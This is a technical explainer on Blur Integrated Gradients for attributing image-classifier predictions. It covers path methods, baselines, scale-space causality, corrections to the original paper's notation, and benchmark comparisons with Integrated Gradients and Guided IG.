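# Blur Integrated Gradients: attributing image predictions along a path of blurred inputs

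## From Integrated Gradients to a path of blurred images

Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG) is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a list. It produces an attribution map, which gives each pixel a positive number if the pixel raised the score for a chosen label and a negative number if it lowered the score. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture, gradually sharpens it back to the original, and adds up how the score responds to each pixel along the way. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) presented it as an improvement on Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and two other Google researchers had published three years earlier.

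An attribution method takes a function F, the network's score for one label, and an input x, and divides the score among the features of x, which here are pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, had in mind uses such as a network that grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. A doctor can use a map of the pixels behind the grade to check whether the network responded to lesions or to something irrelevant, and a developer can use the same map for debugging.

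### Gradients, and what IG adds to them

The natural first try is the gradient, the rate at which F changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay fixed. This works well enough in a linear model, where the rates are just the model's coefficients. In a deep network it often fails because the output levels off, which is called saturation. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gave the network Inception V4 a series of images running from a blank image to a full photograph. The score for the correct label rose sharply near the beginning and then barely moved. The gradient at the full photograph can therefore be close to zero even for pixels on which the score depends heavily.

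Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so the gradient assigns x no credit, even though the function depends only on x.

IG's remedy is to stop measuring the slope only at the end. The user picks a baseline x′, an image meant to carry no information (typically all black), and moves in a straight line from x′ to x. The attribution of pixel i is its total change in value, times the average slope met on the way:

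IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in f.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness, and it provides a way to check the computation, since a computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over finitely many steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the attributions' total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), and they advise adding steps when it falls outside that range.

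Nothing in this bookkeeping requires a straight line. Let γ(t) be any smooth route through the space of images, with γ(0) the baseline and γ(1) the input. Then

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt) dt

defines a path method, and completeness holds for every one of them. The route does affect how the total gets divided, though. Consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so x₁ gets all the credit. But raise x₁ to its full value first, and the function stays at zero until x₂ moves, so now x₂ gets all the credit. Both answers add up correctly.

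Sundararajan and colleagues justify path methods with a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing. According to the theorem, path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness and three other conditions: a variable the function ignores gets zero, a weighted sum of two networks gets the same weighted sum of their maps, and two networks that compute the same function get the same map. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) gives a more exact statement, which also allows weighted averages of path methods. Among single paths, only the straight line treats interchangeable variables alike, which is a reason to prefer it.

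Xu and colleagues object that this last condition does not depend on where the two pixels are in the image, which makes it better suited to data without geometry. More recent axiomatic work has not settled the question either. Several sets of axioms now lead to IG, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance."

The choice affects the attributions. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) took a function of two variables with a single localized bump and rotated the bump around the origin, keeping it far from the input being attributed. The IG attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the line between the baseline and the input. An IG map therefore reflects the network's behavior along the whole path, including at points far from the input image.

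### The baseline problem

In the IG formula, each pixel's score includes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels score zero whatever the gradients are. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the map leaves out the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other single colour, such as white, does the same to pixels of that colour. In their medical analogy, an all-zeros baseline gives no importance to a patient's blood sugar level of zero, although that level would be fatal.

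A black baseline represents absence, and an absent feature should get no credit. Giving black pixels no credit is therefore fair where black means that nothing is there, but not in an image of a killer whale, where black pixels can be part of the animal.

Sundararajan and colleagues ask that a baseline have a near-zero score and contain no signal. The second requirement matters because an image can meet the first by accident or through malicious tampering. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and a map that used it as the baseline would pick up artefacts of the altered picture. They accept random noise as an alternative to black, though they remark that black may give cleaner edges. But noise has a milder form of the same defect as black, since some of its pixels will happen to match the input and get almost no attribution.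 Averaging over many noise images helps but takes more computation. Xu and colleagues regard this averaging as a heuristic fix, and show a noise-baseline map of a starfish with spurious spots outside the animal. They also discuss averaging a map from a black baseline with one from a white baseline.

Xu and colleagues also compare IG maps for a photograph of a baboon, using the same network and label but different baselines. IG concentrates on the pink face and bottom when the baseline is a greyscale copy of the photograph, and emphasizes the light parts of the picture when the baseline is black.

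### Sharpening instead of fading in

The straight-line path from a black image gradually brightens the input. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that this introduces an object's broad outlines and its finest texture, including noise, at the same rate. Deep networks are very sensitive to fine detail, so erratic gradients can enter the sum from the first steps.

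Blur IG brings in the outlines first. It replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbourhood, with Gaussian (bell-shaped) weights whose width σ, in pixels, is the scale. At a large σ only coarse structure is left, and at σ = 0 the picture is back. Xu and colleagues take their reason for Gaussian weights from scale-space theory, the mathematics of smoothing an image by degrees. Writing z for the image and L for its blurred copy,

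L(x, y; σ) = Σₘ Σₙ (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(m² + n²) / 2σ²) · z(x − m, y − n)

and the attribution is the general path formula applied to this sequence of images:

BlurIG(x, y) = ∫ (∂F/∂L(x, y)) · (∂L(x, y)/∂σ) dσ, running from σ = σₘₐₓ down to σ = 0

Anyone who compares these lines with the paper will find differences, because the paper's notation contains some slips, which the published CVPR version shares. It uses a parameter α and a kernel proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/α)/(πα), and describes α as the variance. A Gaussian of that form has variance α/2 along each axis, so α = 2σ². The exponent should contain the summation indices m and n, the distance to the neighbour being averaged. With x and y there, as printed, the weight is the same for every neighbour and the formula doesn't blur anything. Finally, the integral runs from large α down to zero, so α falls at each step, yet the printed sum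 that approximates it has no minus sign. It should read

BlurIG(x, y) ≈ −Σᵢ (∂F/∂L) · (∂L/∂α) · (αₘₐₓ / s), with αᵢ = i · αₘₐₓ / s for i = 1 to s

Following the printed version literally gives a map with every sign reversed. These errors are more typographical than substantive, but *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) repeats one of them, printing the kernel with x and y in the exponent.

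There is a second way to write the integral, and it says more about what the map will look like. Gaussian blurring obeys the diffusion equation, the same law by which heat spreads through a plate:

∂L/∂(σ²) = ½ ∇²L

Here ∇²L is the Laplacian, the sum of the image's second derivatives across and down. It is negative at the centre of a bright spot, positive at the centre of a dark one, and zero where the image is flat. By the chain rule ∂L/∂σ = σ∇²L. Putting this into the integral and turning its limits around gives

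BlurIG(x, y) = −∫ σ · (∂F/∂L) · ∇²L dσ, from σ = 0 to σₘₐₓ

Xu and colleagues write the equation as ∂L/∂α = ¼∇²L. The factor of ¼ is right only if α = 2σ², which confirms the correction above.

At each scale, a pixel's contribution is therefore the network's gradient at the blurred image multiplied by the output of a classical edge and spot detector applied to the photograph. The detector's output would be the same for any network. A bright spot, for example, has a negative Laplacian, so the minus sign makes the product positive wherever the gradient is positive, and the spot receives positive attribution for becoming brighter as the picture sharpens.

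### Two pixels by hand

A toy case, which is not in the paper, shows the machinery at work. Imagine a row of pixels, all black except for one. Call the bright pixel z₀ = 1 and its right-hand neighbour z₁ = 0, and let the "network" be F = z₀ · z₁, which is high only when both are bright. For the blur, replace every pixel by half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Three rounds of this come to a σ of about 1.2 pixels, and (z₀, z₁) runs through

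(1, 0) → (0.5, 0.25) → (0.375, 0.25) → (0.3125, 0.234)

Blur IG follows this list in reverse. The gradient of F with respect to z₀ is z₁, so the attribution to z₀ on each segment is the change in z₀ times the average value of z₁. If the segments are straight, the total for z₀ is 0.0625 × 0.242 + 0.125 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.125, or about 0.109. By the same reasoning, the total for z₁ is 0.016 × 0.344 + 0 − 0.25 × 0.75, or about −0.182. The two attributions sum to −0.073, as completeness requires, because F is 0 at the input and 0.3125 × 0.234 = 0.073 at the start of the path.

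Here is the same input under some other choices:

| Starting image and route | Score of z₀ | Score of z₁ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, straight line (IG) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White, straight line (IG) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| One round of blur, blur path | 0.063 | −0.188 | −0.125 |
| Three rounds of blur, blur path | 0.109 | −0.182 | −0.073 |
| Three rounds of blur, straight line | 0.081 | −0.154 | −0.073 |

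IG from a black baseline gives the dark pixel z₁ a score of zero, since z₁ stays at zero along the whole path. Blur IG gives it a nonzero score, which is sensible because the pixel's darkness keeps F down. This is an improvement. Oddly, though, the blurred image at the start of the path has a higher F than the input, and only because blurring spread light from z₀ onto z₁.

### The baseline that remains

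Xu and colleagues write that Blur IG "eliminates the need for a 'baseline' parameter". This is true in the sense that the user no longer picks a colour, but the path still begins at some image, and the attributions still sum to F(input) minus F(that image). In the table, the split between the two pixels shifts when the path begins one round of blur from the input instead of three. The integral is defined as starting at infinite blur, but in practice it starts at a finite maximum. Xu and colleagues say this maximum should be large enough to leave the image without information, but they don't give a number for it.

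Later users have chosen quite different values for the maximum σ. The reference code, in the *Saliency Library* of Google's PAIR research group, defaults to 50. Kim and colleagues used 35, with 200 steps. Murphy and Shrestha used 10 after finding that 50 did worse on all their metrics, which suggests that the choice of starting point affects the method's performance.

Part of that difference may be numerical, since the spacing of the steps matters a good deal. Suppose the maximum σ is 50 and there are 100 steps. If the steps are equal in σ, six of them fall below σ = 3, where, according to Xu and colleagues, most of the attribution for a Maltese dog accumulates. The printed sum uses equal steps in α instead. The maximum α is then 5,000 and each step is 50, so the first step away from the sharp image reaches σ = 5 and covers all the fine detail.

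Swain and Singhi measured the gap between the summed attributions and the total that completeness requires. They ran the original code with its default settings on the InceptionV3 network, using about 40,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. With evenly spaced points, Blur IG's error was 89% at 16 samples and 11% at 128, while plain IG's was 71% and 7%. When they chose the points to suit the path, Blur IG's error fell to 27% at 16 samples and 4% at 128, the only Blur IG result within the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. These figures are lower bounds on the true error, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum.

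They also found that the gradients along the blur path change fastest about 80% of the way to the sharp image. Two years later, Murphy and Shrestha found most of Blur IG's attribution early in the path. The difference in maximum blur may explain the difference in results. If the first path starts at σ = 50 and takes even steps in σ, its 80% mark is σ = 10, where Murphy and Shrestha's path begins. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper makes the comparison, and the two quantities are not quite the same. If it is right, a path that starts at σ = 10 begins uncomfortably close to the point where the network starts to respond, while one that starts at 50 takes most of its steps through images that barely affect the network.

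The blurred images also depend on what the program assumes lies beyond the photograph's edges, because the blur formula sums over an infinite grid. If it assumes black, heavy blurring darkens the picture. A uniform grey image 224 pixels wide, blurred at σ = 50, would keep about 95% of its brightness at the centre, half at the middle of each side and a quarter in the corners. With ever more blur it would approach black, the old baseline. If the program mirrors the picture at its edges instead, the limit is the picture's average colour. A uniformly blue image would then be identical at every point on the path, so every pixel would score zero even if the network had correctly recognized the colour. The black-pixel problem therefore partly remains with mirroring, but it affects flat areas of any colour instead of one fixed colour.

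The way scores are displayed can also mislead, though this is a smaller problem. One of the two drawing functions in PAIR's library takes absolute values before making a greyscale picture. In the three-round example above, the picture would show the dark pixel as the more important of the two and hide that its score is negative.

Some software uses a blurred starting image without the path of blurred images. Vertex AI, Google's commercial machine-learning platform, has one such option, which was motivated by Blur IG according to the documentation of Google Cloud's *BlurBaselineConfig*. The option applies ordinary IG along a straight line from the most blurred image to the input. Each image on the way is a cross-fade between the two, so a tenth of the finest texture is present after a tenth of the path. The last row of the table shows this method, which gives the same total as Blur IG from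 the same start but divides it differently between the pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues had noted that blurred baselines of this kind are biased towards pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours. The user sets the width of the blur, and the baseline is a black image if the user leaves the setting empty.

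## The scale-space argument for blurring, and its limits

Xu and colleagues begin their case for the blur path with a concern about all attribution methods, which alter the input or the network and track how the score changes. If an alteration removes a feature and the score drops, the drop shows how much that feature mattered. But an alteration can also accidentally add a feature, and then the score may change because the network has detected a different object. They cite the spurious spots in their noise-baseline map of the starfish as an example. They therefore want a path on which every step away from the original image removes features and adds none.

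The argument for blurring takes its definition of a feature from scale-space theory, in which edges and textures correspond to local extrema, points brighter or darker than their neighbours. The path must then satisfy causality, a condition that goes back to Jan Koenderink's 1984 work. Causality requires that, as the blur increases, the value at a local maximum does not rise and the value at a local minimum does not fall.

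The last step is a uniqueness result, their Proposition 2, which they credit to Tony Lindeberg's 1990 paper *Scale-Space for Discrete Signals*. Suppose that blurring takes weighted averages, with the same weights everywhere in the picture. Suppose also that the weights are symmetric and change continuously with scale, and that blurring twice is the same as blurring once by a larger amount (the semigroup property). Then only Gaussian weights satisfy causality.

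The choice of weights matters because averaging can add peaks to a signal. Lindeberg gives the row of pixels 0, 2, −3, 2, 0, which has two peaks with a dip between them. Replacing each value with the plain average of itself and its two neighbours gives 2/3, −1/3, 1/3, −1/3, 2/3, which has an extra peak in the middle. Weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, as in the two-pixel example above, give 0.5, 0.25, −0.5, 0.25, 0.5, which still has two peaks and one dip.

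### Blurring compared with fading

Xu and colleagues illustrate causality with the function x² + 1, treated as a one-dimensional image whose only extremum is a minimum of 1 at x = 0. They plot the function as it is blurred, faded to black and faded to noise. Fading to black darkens the minimum, which breaks causality even though no new extrema appear. Fading to noise is worse because it adds new peaks and dips. Gaussian blur raises the minimum and creates no new extrema, so causality holds.

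The formulas behind the plots slightly undercut the argument. A Gaussian blur of width σ turns x² + 1 into x² + 1 + σ². This raises the whole curve without changing its shape, so the dip stays just as deep relative to its surroundings. Fading to black multiplies the function by a factor a that shrinks from 1 to 0, which gives ax² + a, so the dip gets shallower at every step. If a feature is something that stands out from its surroundings, only the fade weakens this one.

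A parabola is an unusual case because its brightness increases without limit, so the blur always has brighter values to mix in. In a real photograph, blurring does flatten dips. Still, causality constrains absolute brightness, which is not quite the same as constraining how visible a feature is.

### Blurring can create peaks in two dimensions

In the paper's terms, fading to black satisfies a weaker form of causality because it creates no extrema, and blurring satisfies a stronger form because it also doesn't enhance existing extrema. This is right for one-dimensional signals but wrong for photographs, because blurring a two-dimensional image can create new extrema. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, treats the two properties separately. Gaussian blur never increases the number of extrema in a one-dimensional signal, while the rule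 against enhancing them holds in any number of dimensions.

The standard counterexample comes from Lawrence Lifshitz and Stephen Pizer, and Lindeberg retells it. If brightness is treated as height, the image has two broad hills, one taller than the other, with a deep valley between them. A narrow ridge runs from the taller summit down to the lower one without any dips. The lower summit is not a local maximum, because the ridge rises from it. Blurring lowers the narrow ridge much faster than the broad hills. Once the ridge is low enough, the lower summit becomes a local maximum that the original image lacked.

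In two dimensions, blurring can create new extrema, although it never enhances existing ones. Fading to black can enhance extrema but creates none. Choosing a different blur would not solve the problem, because every non-trivial set of weights creates extrema in some two-dimensional image. For this reason, Lindeberg (1994), in *Scale-Space for N-Dimensional Discrete Signals*, bases the theory for images on non-enhancement alone.

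Lindeberg isn't very concerned about the two hills. The ridge is a fine detail that should vanish before the hills do, so he blames the practice of counting extrema, and he expects such events to be few. That is a reasonable answer for image analysis, but it is less reassuring for attribution. For example, a hypothetical network might distinguish a dumbbell from a pair of balls. Blurring removes the thin bar first, so the path for a picture of one dumbbell may pass through images that look like two balls. By the standard Xu and colleagues started with, that path has added an object.

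### The right kernel for pixels

Proposition 2 also has a problem with the kind of image it covers. Xu and colleagues state it for a sum over pixels, but Lindeberg obtains the Gaussian only for continuous signals. For a row of pixels, his conditions lead to a different kernel,

T(n; t) = e⁻ᵗ Iₙ(t)

where n is the distance in pixels, t = σ² is the variance, and Iₙ is a modified Bessel function, a standard function in the mathematics of diffusion. This kernel is what results when every pixel drifts continuously towards the values of its two neighbours:

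∂L/∂t = ½ [L(x + 1) − L(x)] + ½ [L(x − 1) − L(x)]

At a local maximum neither bracket is positive, so the value there can't rise. The same reasoning works for minima.

On a two-dimensional grid, the scale-space conditions don't determine a unique kernel. Blurring can move a pixel's value towards those of its diagonal neighbours as well as its horizontal and vertical ones, and the weight given to the diagonal neighbours is a free parameter. Lindeberg advises keeping this weight at one half or less. If only the diagonal neighbours are used, the grid splits into two interleaved checkerboards whose values never mix.

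The Blur IG formula uses a Gaussian sampled at the pixel positions, which belongs to none of these families. Lindeberg proves that, for one-dimensional signals, going from one sampled-Gaussian blur to a stronger one is guaranteed not to add extrema only if the first is the unblurred original or the ratio of the two variances is an odd integer. If a Blur IG path takes equal steps in σ², the variance ratios between neighbouring blurred images are 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on. With equal steps in σ, they are 4, 9/4, 16/9 and so on. None of these ratios is an odd integer, so the guarantee holds between the original and each blurred copy, but not between consecutive blurred copies.

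In practice this matters very little. Lindeberg finds that the sampled Gaussian is a very good approximation once σ exceeds about one pixel, and that it goes badly wrong only at finer scales. On a path of 100 equal steps up to σ = 50, only one blurred image, at σ = 0.5, has σ below one pixel. Switching to the Bessel kernel also fixes the problem, but there is no similar fix for the two hills.

### From image extrema to what a network detects

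Even a perfect guarantee about extrema in the image would not prevent blurring from raising the network's score. In the two-pixel example, the blur satisfies causality at every step but still raises F. It creates a pair of bright neighbours, which this "network" detects, without creating or enhancing any extremum.

Blurring can also create colours that were not in the original image. Blurring fine red and green stripes weakens them in both the red and green channels, as causality requires, but the result is a flat olive. A network that responds to olive would respond to the blurred image.

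Causality also applies to edges. Brightness at an edge climbs from one level to another without reaching an extremum, but the image's slope peaks there. Blurring an image and then taking its slope in a given direction gives the same result as taking the slope first and then blurring. The slope of a blurred image is therefore itself a blurred image, so causality applies to its peaks too. The argument does not extend to the more complicated patterns that the deeper layers of a network respond to.

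Xu and colleagues report cases in which a new label does appear. As they blurred a violin recording more, an audio network's confidence moved from "violin" to "synthesizer" and then to "singing bowl". (The recording can be blurred because the network takes it as a picture of the sound's frequencies over time.) For 50 photographs of lemons, the most common last wrong label on the path before an image network settled on "lemon" was "ping pong ball".

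They take such results as a sign that the path is natural, because a blurred lemon does look like a ping-pong ball, and they have a quantitative test of this. The argument is reasonable, since the network is responding sensibly to what is left in the picture, and a plausible mistake is better than an artefact of noise. But it is separate from the argument that blurring never adds features. Removing the texture of the peel removes the evidence against a ping-pong ball, so the score for "ping pong ball" can rise even though the picture has only lost information. In a classifier whose scores add up to one, that rise also lowers the score for "lemon", so the attributions partly reflect competition from an object that isn't in the photograph.

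Lindeberg explains why the finest scales matter by noting that tiny, carefully designed noise patterns can change a deep network's output. If changes that small can alter a prediction, we can't learn much about the score from a rule about which way the peaks and dips move.

### The axioms behind path methods

The other argument for Blur IG applies to path methods in general. According to Proposition 1 in the paper by Xu and colleagues, path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, dummy (the earlier condition on ignored variables), linearity (the earlier condition on weighted sums) and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that changing an input's units should not change the attributions, for example when someone converts a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match.

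The cited proof is Friedman's theorem on cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, found that the theorem relies on assumptions that neural networks don't meet. In Friedman's setting, the variables are people's demands for some service, and F is the cost of meeting them. More demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Under these assumptions, the methods that satisfy the conditions are those that use a monotone path, where each variable only rises or only falls between baseline and input, and weighted averages of those methods. A classifier's score, however, can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and attributions can be negative, so nothing rules out a path on which a variable changes direction.

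Their counterexample has two pixels. The path goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then takes the diagonal to (1, 1). It satisfies all four conditions when stretched to fit other baselines and inputs. For F = x₁x₂², the loop around the square contributes −1 to the first pixel and 1 to the second, and the diagonal contributes 1/3 and 2/3. The totals, −2/3 and 5/3, sum to 1 as they should. But F never decreases as the pixels brighten, so no monotone path could have given a negative score.

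For F = x₁x₂, Lundstrom and colleagues show that a path with n clockwise laps followed by the diagonal gives scores of 0.5 + n and 0.5 − n. Paths that double back can therefore produce scores of any size that still satisfy completeness.

Proposition 1 may still be defensible, because the definition Xu and colleagues give doesn't require monotonicity. If "path methods" can use paths that double back, the counterexample doesn't refute the proposition. But Friedman's theorem doesn't prove it either, and Lundstrom and colleagues leave a version of it as an open conjecture.

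They add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, to repair the narrower claim. It says that if F never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, then no pixel may get a negative score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain the intuition in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. If moving a pixel from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers F, then the pixel's input value can't have lowered F. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are monotone path methods and their averages. The result extends to networks with ReLU units, as long as the paths don't run along the kinks where the gradient is undefined.

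### Blur paths double back

The repaired theorem excludes Blur IG. A pixel brightens or darkens under blur according to the sign of the Laplacian, and this sign can change with scale. For example, as blur increases, a black letter on a white road sign in front of a dark forest first gets brighter, because it merges with the sign, and then darker, because the sign merges with the forest.

The two-pixel example shows the conflict exactly if the blur continues until the light has spread so thinly that both pixels reach zero. Blur IG then starts from black, as IG usually does. On the way to the input (1, 0), the bright pixel rises steadily from 0 to 1, while its neighbour rises to 0.25 and falls back to 0. Summed over all the segments, the bright pixel's score is about 0.151 and the neighbour's is about −0.151. On a monotone path from black to this input, though, the neighbour can't leave zero,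 so the product of the two pixels stays at zero. The new axiom forbids the negative score because the product never decreases on such a path.

Lundstrom and colleagues use the same function, baseline and input in another of their counterexamples, where the path runs through (0, 1) and (1, 1) and gives scores of 1 and −1. The blur path makes a similar but smaller detour.

But the detour also makes Blur IG useful for dark objects. With a black baseline, any monotone path gives black pixels zero attribution, as IG does, because those pixels must stay black along the whole path. Averaging several monotone paths doesn't help. A method with a single fixed baseline therefore can't satisfy the repaired set of axioms and also give credit to pixels that match the baseline.

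Which of these to give up depends on what the picture is compared with. The dark neighbour in the example changes nothing relative to an all-black picture, so its score should be zero, but a negative score makes sense if the comparison is with a picture in which it resembles its surroundings. For photographs, the comparison with the surroundings seems more useful, so failing this axiom is not a serious flaw in Blur IG. Lundstrom and colleagues also see a use for non-monotone paths in attributing a prediction to neurons inside the network, whose activity can rise and fall while the picture steadily fades in.

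Giving up monotonicity has a drawback. If the baseline and the input differ in only one pixel, a monotone path method must assign the whole change in score to that pixel, whereas a non-monotone one can assign part of it to other pixels.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

In cost sharing, an absent customer has a demand of zero. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, argue that images have no equivalent definition of absence. Path attribution assumes that the baseline represents the absence of a feature and that everything on the path lies between its absence and its presence. Without a clear definition of absence, nobody can tell whether a path meets this condition. If brightness is the measure, the blur path in the two-pixel example fails it, since the neighbour is at 0 at both ends and reaches 0.25 in between.

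Blurring offers a partial definition of absence as a lack of detail. This definition suits a network that recognizes a dog's breed by its fur, but it works much less well for one that recognizes a lawn by its colour, because the green remains along almost the whole path.

Akhtar and Jalwana use blur only as a first guess at the baseline. Their algorithm adjusts a blurred copy of the picture until the network's raw scores nearly match those for the original, while keeping every pixel at least a set distance from its original value. The path from the adjusted image to the input is a straight line. Along it, they count a pixel's gradient only where it has the same sign as at the input and a smaller magnitude, which is their test for lying between absence and presence.

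This is a strange notion of absence. If the network's scores at the baseline match those at the input, it still detects the object there, and by completeness the pixel attributions would sum to about zero.

The method nevertheless did well in a test that adds and removes pixels in order of their attributions and measures how strongly the network responds. With ResNet-50 on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.53, compared with 0.37 for IG. But when Akhtar and Jalwana kept IG's baseline and added only their check on the path, the score was 0.38, and on two other networks the check alone raised the score by less than 0.01, so nearly all of the gain came from the new baselines. Akhtar and Jalwana did not test Blur IG, whose path may depart further from their condition than a straight line does.

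## How Blur IG compares with Integrated Gradients and Guided IG

Xu and colleagues tested whether blurring is a more natural path than fading. On a natural path, the network's wrong labels should be close in meaning to the right one. To measure this, they used WordNet, a tree of word meanings in which "maltese" sits under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". For 50 correctly classified photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes, they found the last wrong label on the path before the network settled on the right one, and counted the steps through the tree between the two labels.

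The average distance was 8.59 steps for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline. Two breeds under the same parent are two steps apart, so neither path's mistakes were usually close. Xu and colleagues tested whether the gap between the averages exceeds a quarter of a step and got t = 1.674, just above the threshold of 1.660. Their figures imply a t of about 2.9 for a test of whether there is any gap at all. So the gap is probably real, but it is small.

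WordNet also measures how closely words are related in meaning rather than how similar images look, so if the test is unfair, it is probably unfair to Blur IG. Blur IG's "ping pong ball" is far from "lemon" in the tree, while IG's most common last wrong label for lemons was "jackfruit", another fruit, so IG scored better on that class. For the junco, a small bird, however, IG's most common last wrong label was "stingray".

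### Finding the object

Xu and colleagues also measured how well the maps locate objects, using 9,684 ImageNet photographs with human-drawn boxes around the object. Their main score is the AUC, the chance that a random pixel inside the box has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, so random attributions would score 0.5. Blur IG scored 0.738, compared with 0.710 for IG with a black baseline and 0.729 for IG averaged over black and white baselines.

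Two methods that produce coarser maps did better. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late network layer by their gradients and enlarges the result, scored 0.742. XRAI, which segments the image without using the network and then ranks the segments by the IG attributions inside them, scored 0.836. Xu and colleagues argue that XRAI sacrifices faithfulness to the network to produce maps that look coherent, and note that it could use Blur IG's attributions instead of IG's.

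On 141 retinal photographs with outlined lesions, Blur IG had the best AUC, at 0.831, but IG from black was close behind at 0.828. Blur IG scored lower than all three versions of IG on F1, which combines the share of lesion pixels that a map marks with the share of its marked pixels that are lesion. Its F1 score was 0.293, while theirs ranged from 0.296 to 0.344.

Xu and colleagues add that IG is biased towards colour and Blur IG towards shape. Their maps of a baboon show IG's colour bias. The Blur IG map follows the animal's head and limbs, as expected from Blur IG's built-in edge detector.

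### How Guided IG chooses its path

Guided IG takes a different approach to noisy maps. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces part of the noise to steep gradients that point away from the path. In one example, the score barely changes over the last 70% of the straight line from a black image to the photograph, but the gradient stays large because small changes off the line would move the score sharply.

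At each step along its path, IG multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel's value. Irrelevant pixels therefore receive positive and negative attributions that nearly cancel when summed over the image. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the path resemble one another, so each pixel's attributions accumulate along the path instead of averaging out, as they would if the gradients pointed in random directions.

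Guided IG starts at the baseline and computes the gradient. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, it selects the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients and moves only those towards the input. It then recomputes the gradient and selects again, until every pixel matches the input. Each pixel therefore moves when the network is least sensitive to it, and collects little attribution. Completeness still holds, so the attribution goes to pixels whose gradients are large whenever they move.

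A small example, not taken from the paper, shows the effect. Let

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 4x₁(1 − x₁)x₂

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The second pixel makes no difference when x₁ is 0 or 1, only in between. On IG's straight line both pixels are half lit at the same time, and x₂ gets two thirds of the credit. At the start of Guided IG's path the gradient for x₂ is zero, so x₂ moves first and earns nothing. Then x₁ rises alone and gets the full credit of 1. That seems the better answer if the half-lit pictures are only a by-product of the method.

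Guided IG's path can also move far from the straight line, into images unlike those the network was trained on. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this with anchors, evenly spaced points on the straight line that the path must pass through. They run Guided IG separately between each pair of neighbouring anchors. Using more anchors makes the result more like IG's.

Blur IG's path depends only on the image, so two networks get the same sequence of pictures, and a program can prepare them in advance. Guided IG's path also depends on the network, so a program has to compute it one step at a time, and small numerical differences can affect which pixels change first. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, noticed that Guided IG maps looked very different on a GPU and a CPU. When they compressed the photographs as JPEGs, Guided IG's maps changed the most of the three methods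 and Blur IG's changed the least.

Guided IG's path is monotone, since each pixel moves only towards its final value, so it keeps IG's trouble with dark objects.

### The 2021 benchmark

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the methods by AUC on photographs from ImageNet and Open Images and on 165 retinal images. They included an edge detector that averages the brightness difference between each pixel and its eight neighbours and does not use a network. The ImageNet column gives results for an Inception network.

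| Method | ImageNet | Open Images | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| IG, two random baselines | 0.689 | 0.600 | 0.791 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, black baseline, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, black baseline, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Guided IG did best on photographs. On retinal images, it did worse than the edge detector when it used no anchors but came first when it used 20, so the number of anchors matters a lot.

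Blur IG's lead over IG mostly disappears here. It was 0.007 on ImageNet with a black baseline, and on a ResNet IG was ahead, 0.669 to 0.663. With just two random baselines, IG scored higher than Blur IG on ImageNet, although in the 2020 test IG with random baselines had scored 0.709 against Blur IG's 0.738. The retina result also reversed, again by 0.003. Blur IG clearly beat IG only on Open Images, where it scored just 0.013 above the edge detector.

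Smoothing the attribution map can matter more than the choice of path. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many copies of the image with added noise, raised IG's score from 0.655 to 0.773 on ImageNet but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.637 on retinal images. Lesions in those images can be tiny, and smoothing presumably spreads the attribution beyond them.

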